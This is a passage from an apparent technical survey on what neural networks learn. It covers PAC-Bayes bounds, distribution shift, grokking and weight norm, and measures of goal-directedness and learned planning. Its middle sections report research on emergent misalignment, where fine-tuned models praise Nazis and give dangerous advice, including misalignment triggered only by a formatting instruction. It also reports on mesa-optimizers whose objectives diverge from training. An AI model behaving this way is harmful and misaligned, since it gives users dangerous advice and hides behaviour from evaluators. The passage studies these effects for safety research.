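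A bound for a compressed model may also not apply to the original model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier bound for LLaMA2, which applied to a copy compressed to two bits per weight. Bazinet and colleagues' surrogate method avoids the problem but can give very loose bounds. For an unmodified GPT-2 that classified product reviews, it gave an upper bound of 0.152 on the loss, which had a maximum of 0.18, while the measured loss was 0.010.

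### Measuring complexity over behaviours

Most of these bounds measure complexity over parameters or their compressed form, although many parameter settings can compute the same function. In August 2026, Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, separated the two effects. They group together all parameter settings that make the same predictions and prove that

KL over parameters = KL over behaviours + average KL within each group.

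Suppose a prior gives equal probability to four parameter settings, three of which compute a function f and one a function g. If training ends at one particular setting, the KL term over parameters is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whichever function that setting computes. The KL term over behaviours is 0.29 nats for f and 1.39 for g, because the prior gives f a probability of 3/4 and g only 1/4. For f, the parameter KL is 1.10 nats larger because it also counts the information needed to pick one of three settings that make identical predictions.

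This extra term can be very large in a real network. Honavar and colleagues describe a layer of h interchangeable neurons, whose order can add about ln(h!) nats. For 1,000 neurons, that is 5,912 nats. In the example with 50,000 training examples, this would raise the complexity from 1,000 to 6,912 nats and the margin from 10 to 26 percentage points, with no change in what the network does.

Because a network's error depends only on its predictions, the bound still holds with the smaller term. Honavar and colleagues present this as the classical theorem applied to behaviours, not a new bound. They also prove that the behaviour term is the lowest KL possible for any distribution over parameters that produces the same mix of behaviours. Lyle had earlier derived PAC-Bayes bounds for the related case of networks whose predictions stay the same under certain changes to the input.

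Measuring complexity this way removes the penalty for arbitrary details such as neuron order, and assigns lower complexity to functions with more volume under the prior. It also brings back the difficulty of estimating how much prior probability each behaviour has. Honavar and colleagues require behaviours to match exactly and leave approximate matches to future work. They also don't claim that having many equivalent settings causes a network to generalize.

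The grouping can discard the differences between mechanisms that we want to compare, because two circuits that always make the same predictions fall into one group. Honavar and colleagues also allow a version that ignores differences on inputs the data source never produces. In that version, Equal-Count and Nested are the same behaviour.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bracket task shows that a valid bound can imply little about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose again that programs for Equal-Count and Nested take 300 and 400 bits. With 200,000 training strings, no training errors and 95% confidence, the bounds on the error rate are 2.4% for Equal-Count and 2.7% for Nested. Both bounds hold, since neither rule makes mistakes on strings from the training source. Equal-Count has the slightly better guarantee, but if the designer wanted Nested, Equal-Count is wrong on every string that has equal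 numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order.

A few such strings in the training source would not necessarily help. If they made up 1% of it, a network could get all of them wrong and still have a true error of 1%, which is within a bound of 2.4%. The bound would limit the error on those strings only if it were below 1%.

For real networks, the bound would also be too weak to separate the two rules. At three bits per weight, Li and colleagues' smallest transformer takes 159,000 bits to store, which gives an error bound of about 52%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. An Equal-Count network and a Nested network stored in files of this size would have the same bound.

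Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement test also cannot distinguish Equal-Count from Nested, because the two would give the same answer on every string tested. The test compares two networks on unlabelled strings from the training source. If they agree on all of 10,000 such strings, their true error rates on that source differ by at most 0.03 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

### Bounds under distribution shift

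One reply is that other theorems do cover a change in the data. *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) gives the standard form:

error on target data ≤ error on source data + D + λ.

D measures how far apart the two data sources are, and λ is the error of the best single network on both sources together. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a PAC-Bayes version that also adds terms for the shift.

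These bounds are useful when the sources overlap, but the bracket task is close to the worst case. One common choice of D is the largest change, from source to target, in how often two available networks disagree. Because the training data fit both rules, Equal-Count and Nested never disagree on the training source, but they always disagree on equal-count strings in the wrong order. D is therefore 100%, and the bound is vacuous.

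λ also can't be used to identify the right rule, because it is zero whether the designer wanted Nested or Equal-Count. In either case, the intended rule fits both sources. Finding out which rule the designer wanted requires labels from the target source. *ODD* (2025) notes that even when the sources overlap, the difference between them is hard to estimate, which usually makes it hard to predict target performance from these theorems.

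A guarantee therefore has to assume some relation between training and deployment, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasizes. One common assumption is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. This is reasonable for brackets, but it doesn't help here because it holds whichever rule is correct.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on another approach, in which a learner may decline to make predictions on new data when it cannot certify that what it learned will transfer. Applied to brackets, this could prevent confident mistakes on unfamiliar strings, but it would not show which rule the network had learned.

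The problem becomes much easier with labelled examples from the target source. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the target examples played no part in choosing the model, the complexity term disappears and only the number of test examples matters. They tested each of their four specialized models on the other three subjects, and in nine of the twelve cases the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's. The model trained on mathematics gained 25.9 percentage points on general knowledge, while the one trained on database queries fell 4.0 points short on mathematics.

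Li and colleagues tested the bracket networks on 1,000 strings, which is enough to put a network's error rate on strings of that kind within 3.9 percentage points of the measured rate, with 95% confidence. This margin is easily small enough to distinguish a network that follows Equal-Count from one that follows Nested, and it does not depend on how complex either network is.

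## Weight norm and robustness to noise

Training usually does not include the complexity term from a PAC-Bayes bound, but it often penalizes the size of the weights through weight decay. The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small norm. In fine-tuning, the relevant norm is the norm of the change in the weights.

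### Why training favours efficient solutions

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, if the correct answer's logit is 2 higher than the other, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits widens the gap to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss. Larger logits normally need larger weights, and weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the weights, so training settles where the two effects balance. If two circuits produce the same logits on the training data, the one with the smaller norm lowers the loss just as much with a smaller penalty.

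The more efficient circuit doesn't always completely replace the less efficient one. In Varma and colleagues' model, a circuit at strength w has norm P·w^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength 1. In a simple ReLU network, κ is the number of layers, because multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Suppose P is 1 for a generalizing circuit and 2 for a memorizing one, and their strengths add up to 1.

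| Strength of each circuit | Total squared norm, κ = 1 | Total squared norm, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing 1, memorizing 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generalizing 0.8, memorizing 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Generalizing 0, memorizing 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When κ is 1, the mixture has the lowest penalty, because a weak circuit adds very little to the squared norm. When κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest if the network uses only the efficient circuit.

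Gradient descent has a similar tendency without weight decay. Each small step follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of distance, so descent favours changes that reduce the loss a lot with little movement. In the network that outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂, descent raised both parameters by 0.5 from either starting point, taking the shortest route to the line a + b = 1. In deeper networks, descent does not follow the shortest route exactly.

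Like flatness, the norm can change while the function stays the same. In the network that outputs u·v·x, the squared norm is 2 at u = 1, v = 1 and 100.01 at u = 10, v = 0.1. This matters less for efficiency, because weight decay pushes the network towards u = 1, v = 1.

### Memorizing gets more expensive with more data

Varma and colleagues propose that grokking happens because a network quickly learns a memorizing circuit and more slowly learns a more efficient generalizing circuit. Weight decay then strengthens the generalizing circuit and weakens the memorizing one. They tested this explanation by simulating two circuits with adjustable strengths. The delay before generalizing disappeared when both circuits developed at the same speed, and the simulation never generalized when the generalizing circuit was less efficient.

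Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. A generalizing circuit already gets new examples right, so the norm it needs should stay the same.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113. To get networks that only memorized, they gave the training examples random labels. To get networks that only generalized, they used large training sets and checked that the known algorithm for this task accounted for more than 95% of the logits' size. For a given logit size, the weight norm rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. The norms also varied a lot between seeds, and some memorizing networks had lower norms than some generalizing ones at the same logit size.

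If memorizing requires a larger weight norm as the dataset grows and generalizing does not, there should be a critical dataset size at which the two require the same norm. A network that has learned the general rule should then lose it if training continues on a small enough part of the same data, even though the rule still fits every remaining example. Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction and called the effect "ungrokking". Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop occurred at the same size for every strength of weight decay, which the theory also predicts, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in proportion. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks trained from scratch ended with middling accuracy, as expected from a mixture of the two circuits.

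These results are strong because the theory predicted them in advance, but the critical dataset size varies with the network's starting point. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The starting point and efficiency therefore both affect which circuit training finds. Networks can also grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent's bias has the same effect as weight decay in those cases, but acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete.

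The argument also does not apply to Equal-Count and Nested, because more training strings of the same kind would not increase the weight norm that either rule needs.

### A broad and a narrow solution in a language model

Fine-tuned language models let researchers compare solutions that differ mainly off distribution. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it praise Nazis and give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a preregistered survey, experts who did not yet know the result failed to predict it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training produces such a broad change when a narrow one would fit the data.

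Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter chat model on 6,000 examples of subtly bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions. It also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of open-ended questions on other subjects, as judged by another language model.

Getting the model to misbehave only on medical questions was difficult. Even when good advice on other subjects was mixed in and bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. It took twelve good examples for every bad one to bring misaligned answers on the general questions down to 0%, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

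A penalty on changed behaviour worked better. Soligo and colleagues wrote parallel examples of good and bad advice in other areas, such as finance. The training loss included the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on these examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The penalty's effect depends on which examples it covers. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) computed a KL penalty on the harmful training examples. This prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, because the penalty directly opposed what the examples taught.

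A solution can score 0% for misalignment on general questions without being narrow. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when instructed to format its answers as Python strings. Similarly, some models that Soligo and colleagues trained with weaker penalties scored 0% at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes. For their comparisons, they used only solutions that stayed narrow under this scaling.

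### Comparing the two solutions

Soligo and colleagues compared broad and narrow solutions for three kinds of adapter. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers added to a frozen model. All three kinds acted on layer 24 of the model's 48.

- A steering vector is a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's internal signals.
- A rank-1 LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers.
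- A rank-32 LoRA adapter adds 32 such products, so it can make more complicated changes.

Efficiency was measured by multiplying each finished adapter by a range of factors and recording the loss on the bad medical advice. A factor of 0 restores the original model, and a factor of 2 doubles the norm of the change. For all three kinds of adapter, the broad solution reached a lower minimum loss than the narrow solution, which also typically needed a larger norm to reach its own minimum.

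The test for robustness to noise replaced an adapter x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y has the same length as x, this changes the adapter's direction but not its length. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one, again for all three kinds.

This test is not fully independent of the first, because the noise is proportional to the adapter's norm, so an adapter with a larger norm moves further from its solution. If the narrow adapter had twice the norm of the other and the loss curved equally around both, the same ε would raise its loss four times as much. The result could therefore partly reflect the narrow solution's larger norm rather than greater curvature.

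Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty from the narrow solutions and continued training them on the medical data. The steering vector and the LoRA adapters all returned to broad misalignment. When the researchers added the penalty to a broad solution, training eventually made it narrow. They did not find this surprising, because the penalty pushes strongly in that direction.

### Whether the two solutions are equally good

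The broad solution has a lower training loss, so the two solutions are not equally good. Gradient descent would favour the broad solution for that reason alone, and we would expect it to return there after the penalty is removed, as it did. In the free energy formula, a loss difference of 0.01 per example over 6,000 examples gives odds of about 10²⁶ to 1, before counting any difference in complexity.

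The efficiency result is better supported than the other two. Both adapters start from the same loss when the scaling factor is zero. As the factor grows, the broad solution's loss falls past the narrow solution's lowest loss before reaching its own minimum, which typically occurs at a smaller norm than the narrow solution's. So even at equal loss, the broad solution typically needs a smaller change in the weights. The noise test does not correct for differences in loss, and a fairer version would compare adapters with the same loss and norm.

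Soligo and colleagues suggest that the narrow solution has a higher loss because it depends on an imperfect "if medical" condition. Suppose the broad solution gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. The narrow solution gives them 0.65 on 95% of the questions, but its condition misses the other 5%, where it gives them 0.01. It does better on almost every question, but its average loss is 0.64 because the few it misses have a very high loss.

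This explanation remains a hypothesis. Large language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a model could avoid most of these failures by treating doubtful cases as medical. This would still not require it to misbehave on questions clearly about something else.

The penalty itself could also raise the loss, because the narrow solution had to fit the bad medical advice while keeping its answers to similar questions unchanged. Adding a second objective can't lower the best loss available on the first, and often raises it. Measuring how the narrow solution's loss is distributed over the medical examples could help separate the two explanations. A faulty condition should produce very large losses on a few examples, whereas a general conflict with the penalty could raise the loss slightly on many.

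The ranking also depends on measuring change in the weights rather than in behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was about twice as large for the broad solution as for the narrow one, on both medical and general questions. The broad solution therefore changes behaviour more, even though it changes the weights less. A learning procedure that penalized changes in behaviour would favour the narrow solution, as the KL penalty did.

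Soligo and colleagues note that their measurements have little theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether the measurements can predict how a model will generalize.

### Searching for other solutions

If training prefers the broad solution only slightly, changing the training procedure might produce a narrower one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment on general questions than the other.

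With only 24 test questions, the largest such difference was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 to 320 questions, it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so the larger differences were probably noise. Training loss was still a good guide to misalignment, since runs that fitted the financial advice better were generally more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum or several minima that all generalize badly. The search covered one model and one dataset, and changing the learning rate is a fairly weak way to look for a different mechanism.

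*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. The researchers alternated between training a model on risky and safe financial advice. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, so the difference in length had distorted the results on recovery. That difference does not account for the original misalignment, which they reproduced. They did not compare narrow and broad solutions.

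The format of the data also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Mingxuan Li, Qirun Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment on the standard questions fell by an average of 52.5%. A model fine-tuned on code may partly learn to misbehave in response to code, a solution narrower than general misalignment but broader than the task itself.

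They also found that the broad solution does not generalize equally to all questions. The further a test question's internal representation in the original model was from the average representation of the training data, the less harmful the answer was after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice would tend to misbehave more when giving financial advice than when summarizing a medical text. Fine-tuning seems to lose the "if medical" condition more readily than an "if giving advice" condition.

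The broad solutions may not share one mechanism either. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets represented misalignment along nearly the same internal direction, and that removing this direction made them behave better. Mingxuan Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on medical and financial advice, but almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. Their medical-advice model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The efficiency measurements for medical advice may therefore not apply to other kinds of harmful data.

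### How much of the preference comes from pretraining

A language model learns to predict a huge collection of text (pretraining) before developers train it to be a helpful assistant. If pretraining has already built a general representation of harmful behaviour, a small change in the weights could activate it, while a new rule that applies only to medicine would need a larger change. In support of this idea, Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution changes predictions on pretraining data more than the narrow one does when both have the same norm. But they did not vary the pretraining, so they could not show that pretraining caused the difference.

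Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models with those of their pretrained versions, question by question. The average correlation was about 0.3, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation. Internal representations of the questions before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment afterwards. The predictions were about as good whether the representations came from the pretrained model or from the assistant built on it, so these figures do not isolate the contribution of pretraining.

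Askin and colleagues controlled pretraining directly, using a small model and artificial data. Every task had two acceptable answers, which they called "aligned" and "misaligned", though neither was harmful. They pretrained the model on a mixture of both, trained it to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain.

For the easiest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% barely changed the spread to other domains, which stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest task, the spread roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. Stronger learning in the fine-tuned domain does not fully explain this increase, because the spread also grew from 20% to 37% of the effect in that domain.

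*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining text about AI across four realistic models, for example by filtering it or adding more examples of aligned behaviour. It reports that all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and that none was consistently more resistant. Pretraining could still play a large role, because the models could have learned about harmful behaviour from text unrelated to AI.

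These experiments measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single estimate of how much pretraining contributes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested. A more direct test would pretrain several models on different data, fit a broad and a narrow solution in each, and compare the two solutions' norms at equal loss. If pretraining creates the preference, the difference between those norms should change with the pretraining data.

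## What makes a solution goal-directed rather than heuristic

Soligo and colleagues could tell broad solutions from narrow ones by asking fine-tuned models about unrelated subjects. Comparing goal-directed solutions with heuristic ones also requires a way to label them. Some proposed definitions of goal-directedness depend only on a system's behavior, while others depend on its internal computation. Even a thermostat counts as goal-directed under some definitions but not others, so the choice of definition can affect which kind of solution seems simpler.

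### Definitions based on behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a probability. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. For a given record of behaviour,

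P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that agent descriptions give to the observed actions, averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the same for device descriptions. The formula treats the two kinds as equally likely at the start. In the general version, a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ in its average, which penalizes length much as a two-part code does.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description assumes that the object is heading for one of the balloons. The device description assumes that it chooses each move from its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations. The first time a situation occurs, the device description gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, which adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to its length. Once the same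 move has followed that situation k times, its probability is (k + 1)/(k + 4), so each repetition adds less length. The agent description adds 1.39 nats once for the choice of balloon, then more for mistakes and for ties between equally good moves. The table gives the total length of each description in nats, and the method selects the shorter one.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
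| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if goals can change |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85 nats, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The last row shows how much the answer depends on which descriptions the researcher allows. The same path looks like the work of an agent if agents can switch goals, but of a device if they must keep one.

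A very general set of devices causes a different problem because it includes programs that contain a planner. Describing an agent as a device then never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for their running time.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose, measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For a single decision between k actions, the formula is

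MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/k)],

where π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which gives odds of 2 to ½, or an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability is then 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both are perfectly predictable from the utility.

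For longer tasks, the model also accounts for later decisions. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a grid world and found that an optimal policy's score for its true goal fell as they enlarged the target area. More policies reach a large target by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a related comparison, dividing a policy's probability under a more goal-directed way of generating policies by its probability under a less goal-directed one.

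MEG also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its "goal" can be to take exactly the actions it takes. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment.

### Definitions based on internal computation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

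Gradient descent fits this definition, with the training loss as its objective. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective need not match the loss, because training only requires the network to do well on the training data. It can also differ from the "behavioural objective", the goal an observer would infer from the network's actions. Even things that aren't optimizers, such as bottle caps, have a behavioural objective.

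By this definition, a goal-directed network must represent an outcome, evaluate options by how well they achieve it, and use that evaluation to choose. A looser definition would include controllers, which act to reduce the gap between the current state and a desired one without considering alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

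### Three simple systems

Three systems without neural networks show where the definitions differ: a thermostat, a table that stores a planner's choice for every position, and a rule for stepping towards a visible target by comparing coordinates.

| System | Agent or device? | MEG | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Up to 0.69 per decision | No |
| Lookup table copied from a planner | Same as the planner | Same as the planner | No |
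| Coordinate rule | Depends on the devices allowed | Same as a planner that takes the same path | No |

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. If one of the thermostat's two actions is always better and it always takes the better one, it gets the highest MEG score possible for a two-way choice. The thermostat represents a desired temperature but never compares the results of heating and not heating, so it meets only the looser internal definition.

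The lookup table behaves exactly like the planner on every stored position, so no behavioural measure can distinguish them there. Whoever built the table did the search in advance, so using it requires none. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence of their approach, pointing out that the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, is easier to describe by the goal of winning than by its weights, even when it runs without a search program.

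Suppose the target is three cells to the right and two cells up in an open grid. The coordinate rule moves right until the columns match, then up until the rows match. Of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, ten reach the target, so the rule's MEG score for being there after five moves is ln(1,024/10), or 4.63. A planner that took the same path would get the same score. Orseau and colleagues' devices take only the cell ahead as input, so they would describe the path poorly, but a device that took coordinates as input would describe it easily.

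A small rewrite turns the coordinate rule into an optimizer that calculates the distance to the target after each of the four moves and takes the move that leaves the smallest distance. This version looks only one move ahead, and if it breaks ties the same way, it follows exactly the same path as the original rule in an open grid. Both versions take a few subtractions and comparisons, so even someone who had found the relevant part of a network might struggle to tell which one it used.

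### Planning in Sokoban agents

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained by trial and error on levels with four boxes and an 8 × 8 grid. The network had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. Bush and colleagues looked for evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

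Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes on the board that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate.

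To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's internal activity to represent "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes of similar size |
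|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28% to 34% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4% to 32% |

This is strong evidence that the plans affect the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates them is weaker, because it comes from individual examples in which the agent starts to form a blocked route and then replaces it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mechanism for replacing blocked routes in a Sokoban network. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time, using the change in position that each move would cause. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Erasing blocked routes is a form of evaluation, but a simpler one than scoring several workable routes and choosing the best.

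### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. Its developers train the network to predict which moves the search will favour, so the network learns to imitate a planner. It could do this by looking ahead itself or by recognizing patterns on the board.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they changed one detail of the position, recorded the network's internal activity, and copied the activity for one square into the original run. If the copied activity made the network less likely to choose the correct move, that square held information the network needed.

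Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most important other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square. One attention head carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Blocking that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

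These results show look-ahead along one line of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria, so this failure is common on hard puzzles. The look-ahead connections still worked in the failed puzzles. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice,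 and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe moves that grows stronger in the late layers. For example, if look-ahead adds 2 to the score of a sacrifice and the preference for safety adds 3 to the score of a quiet move, the network plays the quiet move. Halving the preference would make it play the sacrifice. They tested this explanation by shifting the activity of a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

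The network also estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the failed puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. A network can therefore contain look-ahead and an accurate evaluation without meeting the internal definition, which requires that it use them to choose. The training objective does not explain the failure, since the search program would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the circuit behind the preference for safety.

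### Arithmetic with many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a very different mechanism in the language model Llama3-8B. They studied short problems such as 226 − 68, with whole numbers up to 1,000. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to solve most problems.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Many rules each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest, though no single rule gives that answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when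 a neuron's activity overlapped with the rule by more than 60%.

They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In a different model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules therefore did not replace an earlier algorithm, at least not after the model first became good at arithmetic.

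This experiment contrasts heuristics with a general algorithm, but a general algorithm need not be goal-directed. Adding two numbers column by column, for example, doesn't involve evaluating outcomes or choosing between actions. The result shows that training can build a capable system from many small rules, but not that heuristics beat planning on a task where planning would help.

### Planning ahead in language models

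A language model can plan openly by writing out its options and comparing them. It is harder to establish whether it also plans internally. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as doing so only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words that lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". They found internal features that represent the planned word. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where a model was right, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely where a model was wrong. Neither change had much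 effect on sentences that needed "a", the more common word. A model may therefore need to plan only when its default answer would be wrong.

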